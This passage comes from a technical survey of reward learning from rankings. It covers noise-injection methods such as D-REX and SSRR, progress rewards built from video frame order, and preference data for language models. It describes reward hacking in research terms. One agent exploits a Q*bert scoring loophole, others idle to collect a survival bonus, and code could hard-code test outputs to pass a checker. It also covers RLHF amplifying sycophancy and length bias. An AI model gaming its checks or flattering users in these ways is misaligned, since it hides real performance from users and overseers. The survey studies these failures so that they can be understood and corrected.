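Brown and colleagues included the survival bonus because they pass the learned reward through a function that only outputs positive numbers. Any such reward encourages the agent to stay alive, which is often enough to score points in an Atari game. D-REX did better than the bonus in every game but Pong. In Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can stay alive indefinitely by doing nothing, the bonus earned almost no points, so the D-REX reward must have captured something about the game. But in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, the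 bonus alone beat the best demonstration, so beating the demonstrator in those games is weak evidence that the network learned the demonstrator's goal from the ranking. In Q\*bert, the D-REX agent also exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

In Hopper, GAIL did better than D-REX and more than doubled the best demonstration's return, even though it is only trained to imitate. D-REX's returns varied much more, with a standard deviation of 1,574 against 692 for GAIL, so the gap between their averages may be partly chance.

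The Atari results also depended on knowledge that the engineers added by hand. For each game, they recorded four trajectories in which the player did nothing for 500 steps, and ranked these below all others. Without these trajectories, the learned reward often included a small bonus for just being alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen to collect it. Ranking inaction last is sensible in a game, but the engineers note that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations.

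### When noise doesn't make behaviour steadily worse

The cloned policies' average returns fell almost steadily as the noise level rose in all nine tasks. However, the team had to set the lowest Atari noise level at 0.02 instead of 0, because a cloned policy without any randomness tends to get stuck. In Breakout, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and a policy that never tries this action waits forever, so a little noise improves it.

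*Imitating the Imperfect* argues that in more complex domains performance may not fall steadily. It also points out that D-REX treats all its demonstrations as equal in quality, so a mixture of good and bad demonstrators needs a different method.

Ranking runs by noise level can also give the right order on average but the wrong order for individual runs. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that the damage depends on whether the noise hits a vital state. A robot can take many random steps in an open field without harm, but a single random step at the edge of a cliff may end the run. The argument for D-REX doesn't cover this case because it is based on the number of mistakes, not their severity. They also object that random actions produce only a narrow range of bad behaviour. A network's training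 data from noisy runs may include plenty of twitching and stumbling but no examples of, say, a robot walking smoothly in the wrong direction.

This matters for human demonstrators, who make other kinds of mistakes. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) collected one demonstration from each of 40 non-experts, who controlled a robot that put toppings on ice cream. Some actions that looked like noise were deliberate. Fourteen people gently shook the jar to check that the gripper held it, and 17 first poured out a few toppings to see whether the jar was in the right place. The paper concludes that neither partly trained agents nor perfect demonstrations with added noise are good substitutes for imperfect people. The D-REX experiments used demonstrations only from partly trained agents, so they don't show how well the method works on demonstrations like these.

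Ranking trajectories by noise also rewards any feature that noise disrupts. Brown and colleagues present this as an advantage, because features that fade as noise rises are probably good. But random actions make almost any robot move jerkily, so smoothness will correlate with rank whether or not the task calls for it. An agent could then learn to collect reward for smooth movements that don't accomplish the task.

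### Using the amount of noise as well as the order

D-REX throws away the size of the difference between noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what this can lead to. Take three runs with rising noise and predicted totals r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ stay fixed, the part of the Bradley-Terry loss that depends on r₂ is

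ln(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + ln(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂))

which is lowest when r₂ lies exactly halfway between the other two. The halfway point is the same for noise levels of 0, 50 and 100% as for 0, 1 and 100%, although a run with 1% noise should be nearly as good as one with none. The problem is probably milder in practice, because the proof treats the totals as free numbers. A network computes them from the states in each run, and runs with 0% and 1% noise contain much the same states.

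The researchers then measured how performance really falls. They trained good policies for five Atari games and five simulated robots, added noise, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted the returns almost perfectly:

return at noise ε = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

Here x₀ is the noise level at the middle of the drop, k sets how steep the drop is, and c and y₀ set its size and height. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. On the flat parts of the curve, runs with different noise levels are about equally good, so the labels D-REX gives them are close to random. However, the researchers measured these curves on well-trained policies, and a copy of a weak demonstrator may behave differently.

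Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), replaces the ranking with a curve.

1. Learn a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that also produces a reward function. The team's variant, Noisy-AIRL, adds noise during this step so that the rough reward also works on noisy behaviour.
2. Run the policy at many noise levels and score the runs with the rough reward.
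3. Fit the S-shaped curve to these scores.
4. Train a new reward network so that its total for each run matches the height of the curve at that run's noise level.

The curve smooths out errors that vary from run to run, but it can't correct a rough reward that is consistently wrong about the effect of noise, because the curve's shape comes from that reward.

The next table shows the correlation between the learned rewards and the true return, averaged over five trials. Both methods used the same noisy runs, produced either by a cloned policy, as in the original D-REX, or by Noisy-AIRL.

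| Robot | D-REX, cloned policy | SSRR, cloned policy | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

In Hopper, D-REX and SSRR both failed completely on runs from the cloned policy and did well on runs from Noisy-AIRL, so the source of the runs mattered far more than whether the method used their order or a curve. In Ant, good results required both the Noisy-AIRL runs and the curve. SSRR had only a small advantage with the cloned policy, and D-REX did much worse with runs from Noisy-AIRL than with runs from the cloned policy. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise may degrade the cloned Ant policy in a way that happens to suit the Bradley-Terry loss.

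SSRR's trained policies showed the same advantage, with returns of 2,853 in HalfCheetah, 3,298 in Hopper and 3,944 in Ant, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. Both methods beat the best demonstration in all three tasks. For each method, however, the researchers trained five rewards and used the one that correlated best with the true return, which is usually unavailable to someone who needs a heuristic ordering.

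They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis. A person guided the arm through five mediocre strokes, and the researchers added nine levels of noise to its joint speeds. The trained arm returned the ball 32% faster and with more spin than in the demonstrations, counting only successful strokes. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for a policy trained with AIRL alone.

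Later work kept the idea but changed how the bad examples are produced. SSRR, the 2021 method from Chen and colleagues, degraded trajectories systematically instead of at random, and the learned rewards correlated with the true return about as well as before or better. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) still described SSRR as the state of the art for continuous control. The 2023 paper adds contrastive learning, which teaches a network to place similar examples close together and different ones far apart, so that the reward generalises better.

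### The demonstrator above the agent

An engineer who has demonstrations from an expert can also label them as better than whatever the agent does. Ibarz and colleagues did this in their Atari experiments, where the agent first learned to imitate an expert game tester and then played by itself. The oracle labelled 500 pairs of clips from this early play. A program then paired each of the 1,000 clips with a random clip from the expert's games and marked the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 labels to the oracle's 6,800 without further queries to the oracle.

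Some of these labels must be wrong, because the expert's clip may show an empty corridor while the agent's clip shows the agent scoring a point. The automatic labels still helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, the three games that are hardest to explore. An automatic label always favours one clip, whereas the oracle's comparisons often end in ties in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. Automatic labels also train the network to assign high reward to the places an expert reaches, which may lie far beyond anything the agent has found. In Private Eye, an agent that learned from demonstrations and the oracle's comparisons did worse than one that only imitated the expert, unless it also had the automatic labels.

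The expert was very good at these three games, with average scores of about 72,000 in Private Eye, 71,000 in Hero and 33,000 in Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout, where the expert averaged 38, the automatic labels lowered the agent's score. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations. Strong Breakout players dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce behind it, and the expert never did this.

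Weak demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, though. The expert also lost at Pong by an average of eight points and scored only 641 in Enduro, where the trained agent reached 1,200, but the automatic labels made no significant difference in either game. It is plausible that the labels did harm in Breakout, but there is little evidence for it, since scores varied a great deal between the three training runs depending on whether the agent discovered the tunnel by itself.

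Comparing the expert only with the agent's early play probably helped. An agent that has just begun to learn by imitation is nearly always worse than the person it imitates, even if that person is mediocre. If the program had kept adding labels that ranked the expert above the agent during training, many would have been wrong in Pong and Enduro once the agent overtook the expert.

Self-play fine-tuning of language models does renew the comparisons, which leads to a related problem. In each round, the model answers prompts that already have human-annotated answers, and trains to prefer the annotated answers to its own. As the model improves, its answers come to resemble the annotated ones. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) shows that the advantage of the annotated answers then vanishes and the training objective becomes a constant, which gives the model nothing to learn from and makes training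 unstable. *SPACE* (2025) finds that all the self-play methods it compared improved on the starting model, and proposes a different loss that kept the gains stable from round to round.

The rule also requires one side to be better than the other. Kim and colleagues point out that a ranking doesn't apply to demonstrators who are equally good but specialise in different tasks. They instead specify a limit on how far each demonstrator's return could fall short of the best possible return, and keep every reward function that fits all of these limits. This allows equally good demonstrators, but someone has to know the limits, which is harder than knowing who is better.

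### Using the rules to choose a reward instead of training one

Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, use two of these rules to grade reward functions that a language model has written as program code. They start with a description of the task, a single expert trajectory and a stock of unlabelled recordings. A good reward function should give the expert at least as high a return as any recording in the stock, and a higher return than noisy copies of the expert's own trajectory. The grade is the average of two shares:

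grade = ½ × (share of recordings at or below the threshold + share of noisy copies below it)

The threshold is the expert's return with a small margin, because the stored data may contain other expert trajectories. If 80 of 100 stored trajectories and 15 of 20 noisy copies pass, the grade is ½ × (0.8 + 0.75) = 0.775. The language model then compares the best and worst candidates, explains why one is better, and revises the code. Across many datasets of simulated robot behaviour, the resulting rewards matched or beat those of recent methods for labelling stored data.

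The team took the idea of noisy copies from D-REX but, unlike D-REX, left the last step of each copy unchanged. That step often shows whether the attempt succeeded, and noise there could turn a failure into a success or the reverse.

Wrong comparisons probably do less harm here than in D-REX, because they only affect the choice between programs that already follow the description of the task. But the noisy copies are a weaker test than D-REX's noisy runs. Sun and colleagues add noise to the recorded numbers without running the simulator, so the copies show movements that no robot could make. A reward function could rank every copy below the expert, and so get full marks on that half of the grade, just by penalising jitter.

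## Ordering moments within a demonstration by time

Time can also order the moments within a single attempt. If a video shows a robot successfully opening a drawer, the later frames are probably closer to the goal than the earlier ones. An engineer can therefore rank any two frames by their position in the video, without an annotator or a record of the robot's actions. A ten-second video at 5 frames per second has 50 frames, which gives 1,225 labelled pairs (50 × 49 / 2). The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common source of labels for robot rewards.

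Frame order shows which states tend to come later in a good attempt, but not which of two attempts was better, as a ranking of whole trajectories would. The network therefore learns a progress score for each state, which the engineer has to turn into a reward. One option is to reward the agent at every step with the score of its current state, which also rewards it for staying in a high-scoring state. The other is to use the change in score from one step to the next as the reward. With no discounting, a loop that ends at the score where it began then earns zero total reward, so the agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth.

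### Rank2Reward: which frame came later

An early method of this kind comes from Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*. They fit a score u to pairs of frames with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, treating the later frame as the preferred one. They set the score of the starting frame to zero, so the chance that a frame s ranks above the start is

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s)))

The network learns only from successful demonstrations, so its scores for states outside them are unreliable. Yang and colleagues show this in a maze with two walls, using 20 demonstrations that run from the top left to the bottom right. The network gave high scores to places that appeared in none of the demonstrations, and an agent that always moved towards a higher score might not have reached the goal.

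They therefore train a second network to estimate D(s), the probability that a frame comes from a demonstration and not from the agent. The full reward is

reward = ln p(s) + α [ln D(s) − ln(1 − D(s))]

Suppose α is 1 and two frames both have p = 0.9. If D is 0.5 for the first frame, the second term is zero and the reward is −0.11. If D is 0.1 for the second frame, the second term is −2.20 and the reward drops to −2.30. The agent loses more by straying from the demonstrations than it could gain from a falsely high progress score. The team keeps retraining the second network as the agent's behaviour changes, while the ranking network stays fixed. A similar penalty made Tien and colleagues' agents perform worse, so it doesn't always help, and Yang and colleagues found that theirs was sensitive to changes in the background.

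On a real robot arm, Rank2Reward and GAIL, which is close to Rank2Reward without the ranking term, both learned to reach and to push, but Rank2Reward was more precise. Rank2Reward also learned to push an object around an obstacle, open a drawer and draw, all of which GAIL failed to learn. In a sweeping task, Rank2Reward cleared the table, while GAIL left 60% of the objects. In eight simulated tasks, Rank2Reward was clearly the best method in four but worse than the best alternative in two, pushing and door opening.

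### TimeRewarder: how far apart two frames are

Rank2Reward uses only the order of two frames. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, also use the time between them. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the network learns to predict

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In a video of 101 frames, the target for frames 21 and 71 is 0.5. For the same frames in reverse order it is −0.5, and for two neighbouring frames it is 0.01. The reversed pairs serve as examples of moving away from the goal, although every video shows a success.

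During training, the agent's reward at each step is the predicted distance between the current frame and the next. Small differences therefore matter, so Liu and colleagues pick a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. In the 101-frame video, neighbouring frames then make up 19% of the training pairs, compared with 2% if they picked pairs at random. They also divide the range from −1 to 1 into 20 bins and have the network predict a distribution over the bins instead of a single number. Without the bins, performance fell sharply in tasks where long preparation precedes a brief decisive movement, such as lifting a ball.

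Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, using 100 videos of a scripted expert for each. After 200,000 training steps, the agents succeeded almost every time in nine of the ten tasks. In nine tasks they also did better than agents trained on the simulator's own hand-written reward, which researchers usually treat as an upper limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the hand-written rewards giving little guidance before the robot touches the object, whereas the videos show the whole approach.

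This result depended on a bonus for completing the task as well as on frame order. The team set the bonus at ten times the largest progress reward in the first 100 attempts. Without the bonus, the agents completed parts of the tasks but never succeeded within the 200,000 steps. The progress reward guided them towards success, but they also needed a separate signal when they achieved it.

The reversed pairs mattered most in tasks where failed grasps are common. When the network learned only from pairs in forward order, it scored failed grasps as partial progress, and success fell sharply in the basketball task and in one where the robot pushes a kettle with a stick.

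### Rank-Then-Act: rewarding recognisable order

Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Then-Act*, use a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. They show it frames from an expert video, with the first frame in place and the others shuffled, and train it to recover the original order. The shuffling prevents the model from simply giving later inputs higher ranks. Its training reward is Spearman's rank correlation, which for n frames without ties is

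ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a frame's inferred and actual rank. The correlation is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. If the model swaps the middle two of four frames, it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The team then freezes the model and uses it to train an agent. Every 15 steps, the model receives the agent's last 15 frames in shuffled order, and the agent's reward is the same correlation between the inferred order and the actual one. Behaviour that moves recognisably towards the goal scores well, and aimless behaviour scores near zero. The reward does not measure how much progress the agent made, so a window with a little progress can score 1 just like a window with a lot.

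The table shows success rates, averaged over five runs, in three levels of Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle game, and in the opening of a Kirby game.

| Reward | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-Then-Act | 100% ± 0 | 72% ± 35 | 32% ± 27 | 7% ± 9 |
| Rank2Reward | 60% ± 28 | 20% ± 0 | 13% ± 9 | – |
| Same method, untrained model | 47% ± 25 | 0% ± 0 | 4% ± 8 | 0% ± 0 |
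| Reward only for finishing the level | 50% ± 22 | 7% ± 9 | 20% ± 0 | 40% ± 28 |

Rank-Then-Act did best in all three Catrap levels, although its results in levels 4 and 6 varied widely between runs. In Kirby, a reward for finishing the level worked better.

The team also trained the ranking model on videos of people assembling sofas, and agents using it still solved Catrap's level 2 every time. Since sofa videos can't teach the aim of a puzzle game, the reward in easy levels may mostly measure whether the agent keeps moving on instead of repeating itself. That was not enough in level 4, where the success rate with this model was 7%. In Meta-World, the model sometimes gave high scores to attempts that looked plausible but failed, and Rank-Then-Act needed a GAIL-style term to match the full version of Rank2Reward.

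### When a later frame is not a better one

All three methods assume that a successful demonstration moves steadily towards the goal. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot moving a cup from a table to a shelf when the cup slips and falls back onto the table. The table below describes such a recording, in which the robot then picks the cup up again and finishes the task. The time label is the elapsed share of the recording, and the last column is a rough judgment of real progress.

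| Step | What the frame shows | Time label | Real progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cup on table, gripper empty | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | Gripper holds cup on table | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Cup in the air | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Cup back on table, gripper empty | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 7 | Gripper holds cup on table | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 8 | Cup in the air | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | Cup on shelf | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Between steps 4 and 5, the time label rises by 0.1 even though the drop undoes all the progress so far. The seven frames form 21 pairs. Ordering by time ranks 15 of them correctly and three wrongly. In the other three, the two frames are equally good, but the later one is ranked higher.

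A network doesn't always learn these labels exactly. If it takes one frame at a time and the cup lands where it started, the frames at steps 0 and 5 look the same, so the best it can do is predict their average label, 0.25. It likewise predicts 0.45 for the cup in the gripper and 0.6 for the cup in the air. The drop then lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.25, as it should. But if the cup lands on its side, no earlier frame looks the same, so the network can learn the label of 0.5 and score the fallen cup higher than a cup in the gripper. A network that takes several recent frames as input can distinguish the first lift from the second, so it can reproduce the time labels and reward the drop.

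Some tasks need the history, so giving the network only single frames doesn't always work. Liu and colleagues describe a robot whose hand passes the same point twice, once on its way to open a drawer and again as it withdraws after putting something inside. The first pass is four steps from the end and the second is one, so a network that takes single frames predicts 2.5 for both. The frame after the first pass is three steps from the end, more than the predicted 2.5, so a necessary movement looks like a step backwards. The team suggests adding earlier frames as input and names frequent back-and-forth motion as the method's main limitation.

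Maksyuta and colleagues tested their reward on recordings edited to play forwards and backwards repeatedly. With one-second windows, the accumulated reward kept rising even though the robot made no progress. With windows of three to five seconds it levelled off or fell, and with longer windows the reward was close to zero. The window therefore has to match the length of the movements that might repeat.

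Pauses cause a milder error. If a robot stands still for three seconds of a ten-second video, the time label rises by 0.3 while nothing changes. Failed attempts are a bigger problem, because the last frame gets a label of 1 whether the cup is on the shelf or on the floor. Labelling every frame of a failed attempt 0 would also be wrong, since the robot may have done most of the task before failing. Rank2Reward, TimeRewarder and Rank-Then-Act avoid the problem by learning progress only from successful videos, so their progress networks never learn from a real failure.

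### A test that misses setbacks

Researchers often check a progress score by measuring how well it correlates with frame order in successful videos. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that any score that rises with time passes this test, whether or not it tracks the task. They tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, including some in which the robot made progress and then lost it. Step-by-step scores followed the course of the attempt more closely than the state of the task. The best final scores still ranked whole attempts well enough for choosing or filtering recordings.

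In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in recordings of robot-arm operators who sometimes made a mistake and tried again. Robometer, a general reward model that learns from time labels and comparisons of whole trajectories, had a frame-order correlation of 0.994, the highest of the four methods compared. Yet it scored the state before a mistake above the state at the retry in only 8.6% of comparisons.

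### Reversed and repeated frames

An engineer can create setbacks by editing successful videos. *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a progress model on a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. According to Liang and colleagues, Wang's team kept, repeated or reversed the frames in pieces of the training videos, so that the progress label rises, stays level or falls. The team also collected 800 flawed trajectories with frames labelled by people. The model was the most accurate on these trajectories and on standard tests with expert videos, and using its scores improved robot policies in simulation and on real robots. These results reflect the new kind of network as well as the edited videos.

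Nie and colleagues point out that editing videos can't produce states missing from the originals. For example, a reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the robot lowering it carefully, which looks nothing like a cup rolling across the table. The reversed pairs in TimeRewarder have the same limitation.

### Preferences around retries

Qin and colleagues use real mistakes instead. In ReTVL, their method, an annotator marks the moment when the operator starts to correct a mistake. They assume that progress falls before this moment and recovers afterwards, so they rank frames from shortly before or after the mark above frames closer to it. They fit these rankings with a Bradley-Terry loss that gives less weight to frames further from the mark, and use ordinary time labels for the rest of each successful recording.

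The researchers trained the model on 30 recordings for each of four tasks and tested it on 20 others per task. The table compares it with two alternatives built on the same network. One, RECAP-Value, learns to predict how many steps remain before success. The other uses time labels that the researchers lowered by hand around each retry.

| Method | Correlation with frame order | State before mistake scores above retry | State after recovery scores above retry |
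|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 29.6% | 85.4% |
| Hand-lowered time labels | 0.994 | 48.6% | 74.2% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 74.0% | 96.7% |

Lowering the labels helped, but preferences helped much more. A preference only records which frame is better, so nobody has to guess how much the mistake set back progress. However, the test favours ReTVL, because it checks for the same fall and recovery that the method assumes.

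The effect on robot behaviour is more independent evidence. The team trained policies to copy recorded actions and gave each short run of actions a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how much the progress score rose. ReTVL gave harmful actions an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for RECAP-Value. Policies trained with ReTVL's weights succeeded in 64 of 80 trials, compared with 50 for RECAP-Value and 33 when every action had the same weight. ReTVL did best in all four tasks, although each task had only 20 trials. ReTVL also assumes that corrections work, so it labels the frames after a correction as better even when the correction fails.

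### Relations between events

Event2Reward handles corrections that fail as well as those that work. Annotators mark where an attempt stalls, goes backwards, recovers, or stops making progress for good. After a drop and a recovery, the frames in between should score lower than both the frame before the drop and the frame after the recovery. If p is the score of a frame in between, the penalty is

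max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

where m is a required margin. With scores of 0.6 before the drop and 0.55 after the recovery, and a margin of 0.1, a frame that scores 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025. A frame that scores 0.45 or less incurs none. Time labels apply only to successful attempts without such events. During policy training, the agent receives the discounted change in score on top of the task's own reward.

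Nie and colleagues tested what each kind of label contributes by training agents on four simulated tasks, with five runs per task. The first column of results is the average success rate during training. The second is the share of comparisons the model got right on failed attempts where the robot lost progress and never regained it. The third is the typical range of the model's scores within a trajectory.

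| Labels | Average success | Comparisons right | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 19.6% | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Time and trajectory preferences | 19.4% | – | – |
| Event relations only | – | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Time and event relations | 36.7% | 54.5% | 0.510 |

Preferences between whole trajectories added nothing, probably because they don't show when progress was lost. Combining event relations with time labels nearly doubled the success rate. Event relations alone gave worse agents in all four tasks, because the scores hardly varied and the agent got almost no reward. Time labels are therefore still useful for setting the scale. Even the combined model got only slightly more than half of the comparisons right, so it must still reward many setbacks.

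Across 40 simulated tasks, agents trained with Event2Reward succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for agents that received only the task's own reward. Two other progress models, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, raised success to only about 48%. In two of the four groups of ten tasks, agents trained with either of these models succeeded less often than agents that received only the task's reward, though in one of those groups Robo-Dopamine's shortfall was less than 0.1 percentage points.

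After 30 minutes of training on real robots, Event2Reward reached 60.0% success in three insertion tasks and 90.0% in three other tasks, compared with 37.8% and 81.7% for Robometer. These comparisons are between whole systems with different training data, so they don't isolate the effect of the event labels.

Adapting the model to a new real-robot task took only ten recordings and about a minute of annotation, but the team had first trained it on about 20,000 hours of video and on event labels from a collection of about 100,000 robot recordings. People and the language model GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the events independently. On one part of the collection, they agreed on the main type of event in 88% of recordings.

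## Ranking the answers of language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, so a finished answer is a trajectory. A checker can rank answers by comparing them with the correct result, people can rank them by comparing them with each other, and a rule can rank them by which model wrote them.

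Reward learning for language models differs from that for robots and games in two ways. The reward network, usually called a reward model, gives the whole answer a single score, so no segment takes its label from a longer recording. Judges also compare answers to the same prompt, so a score is meaningful only relative to other answers to that prompt.

Developers can use a ranking in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, then train the language model to score highly without drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It treats

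β ln(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before training)

as the answer's reward, and adjusts the language model itself until these rewards fit the ranking. With β at 1, a model that has become twice as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one has a reward gap of ln 4, which gives the labelled order a probability of 80%.

### Answers that a program can check

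A checker for mathematics compares the final result with a known one, and a checker for code runs the program on a set of tests. Both usually return only right or wrong, so they can't rank two right answers or two wrong ones. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, only 18% of pairs of its answers (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) contain one right and one wrong answer. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) paired answers from a larger and a smaller model and found that an exact match with the known result separated only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which presents a family of openly documented language models, drops any group of answers that all receive the same reward during reinforcement learning, because the model can't learn from such a group.

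A checker can also accept a bad answer. Suppose a coding task comes with three tests. A program that recognises the three inputs and returns stored outputs passes them all, so it ranks above a general solution that fails one test because of a small bug. This error is systematic, and training on the ranking reinforces it. Storing the outputs is harder when the model can't see or predict the tests.

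A correct final result is also weak evidence of sound reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result matters as a training signal. They used DPO to train a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on answers that a model with 4 billion had given to 3,500 mathematics problems. In one run, the preferred answer was right and the rejected one wrong. In the others, both were right, both were wrong, or the wrong answer was preferred to the right one.

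All four runs improved on the starting score of about 71.1% in mathematics. Preferring right answers to wrong ones worked best, at 73.0%, and the worst run reached 71.9%. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the result. That doesn't easily explain why the reversed pairs helped, since the preferred answers there presumably had the worse reasoning. Some of the gain may come from the training itself, regardless of the labels. Another of their experiments supports their conclusion better. They had a language model rate the reasoning in 16,500 pairs and kept the 5,000 with the largest differences in quality. Training on those 5,000 worked as well as or better than training on all 16,500.

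### What people reward besides quality

Most requests to a language model have no checkable result, so developers ask people which of two answers is better. People tend to choose the longer one. In the human comparisons used by *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), a rule that always picks the longer answer matches the human choice 59.4% of the time. This preference is partly reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. But the effects of length and content are hard to separate, so a reward model trained on such comparisons may favor length itself, and a language model could then score higher just by writing more.

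People also favour answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite earlier evidence that this holds after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. They suggest that a judge may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture, but did not test, that if shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

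### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief the user has expressed, and work out when training on a reward makes it more common. They assume that training reaches its ideal end point, where the model's original probability of each answer is multiplied by exp(w × reward) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A larger w means that training pushes harder towards high rewards.

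Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false claim in a share p of its answers. After training, the share is

p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(w × reward) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. Sycophancy on that prompt rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If p is 20%, every agreeing answer earns 1 and every correcting answer earns 0, then a w of 1 raises the share to 40% and a w of 2 raises it to 65%. If the model agreed only 1% of the time to begin with, a w of 1 raises the share to just 2.7%. A model that is sure of its facts therefore has little sycophancy for the training to amplify.

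When w is small, training favors the kind of answer with the higher average reward. When w is larger, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse this. Suppose correcting answers always earn 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth earns 5. The agreeing answers earn only 0.5 on average, and a w of 0.1 lowers their share from 20% to 19.4%. But a w of 1 raises it to 59%. A developer who checks only the average rewards would miss this increase.

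The reward gets its bias from comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. People can therefore choose agreement more often than not and still produce a reward that favours correction on average. If judges choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall, but the log-odds in the tenth pair are negative enough to make the average slightly negative.

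To measure how often public reward models score agreement above correction, the team took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion or an objection from the user. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

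The experiment supports the account of how training amplifies a biased reward. It doesn't show where the bias came from, since the team measured the reward models and not the people who provided the labels. The answers were also written to specification, and a model answering without those specifications might produce different ones.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops the increase, which is to subtract

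max(0, (1/w) ln(m₁/m₀))

from the reward of each agreeing answer. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0 and a w of 1, the penalty is 1, and the share stays at 20%. Applying it requires a program that can recognise agreement with a false claim, and a model in training could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

### Larger models above smaller ones

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* ranks answers by how they were produced instead of using a judge. It assumes that answers are better when they come from a larger model or from a prompt with more or better worked examples.

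1. Write answers. For each question, five combinations of model and prompt each produce one answer. The models have had no training on human preferences.
2. Rank them by the rule. Five answers give ten ordered pairs.
3. Filter the pairs. The filters remove evasive answers and pairs in which the preferred answer is suspiciously short. They also remove pairs whose order conflicts with a reward model trained on an online question-and-answer forum.
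4. Fit a reward model to the remaining pairs, then use it to select good answers for the language model to imitate and to train the model further with reinforcement learning.

The reward model trained on the size-based ranking agreed with people on 65.2% of test pairs, compared with 71.8% for one trained on the full set of human comparisons. Picking the longer answer agreed with people on 59.4% of pairs, which makes it a more demanding baseline than chance. Over that baseline, the size-based ranking achieved a little under half of the improvement that human labels did.

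In a human evaluation, people preferred the final language model to Alpaca 55.0% of the time and to Dolly-v2 58.5% of the time. Alpaca was trained on answers from a stronger commercial model, and Dolly-v2 on answers written by people. The whole procedure can therefore compete with training on those sources, but both the ranking and the answers chosen for imitation contributed to the result.

### Learning from two weak models

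Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, simplify the rule to two models from the same family. The larger model writes every preferred answer and the smaller writes every rejected answer. They then train a third model, the student, with DPO, without fitting a separate reward model. They claim that the student can improve even if neither of the other two models is better than it, because it learns from the difference between them.

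In a small experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters initially wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. After it was trained to imitate answers with three sections, it wrote 4.4. When it was instead trained with DPO to prefer three sections to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three sections left it at about 6. As with T-REX, the model extrapolated beyond the examples.

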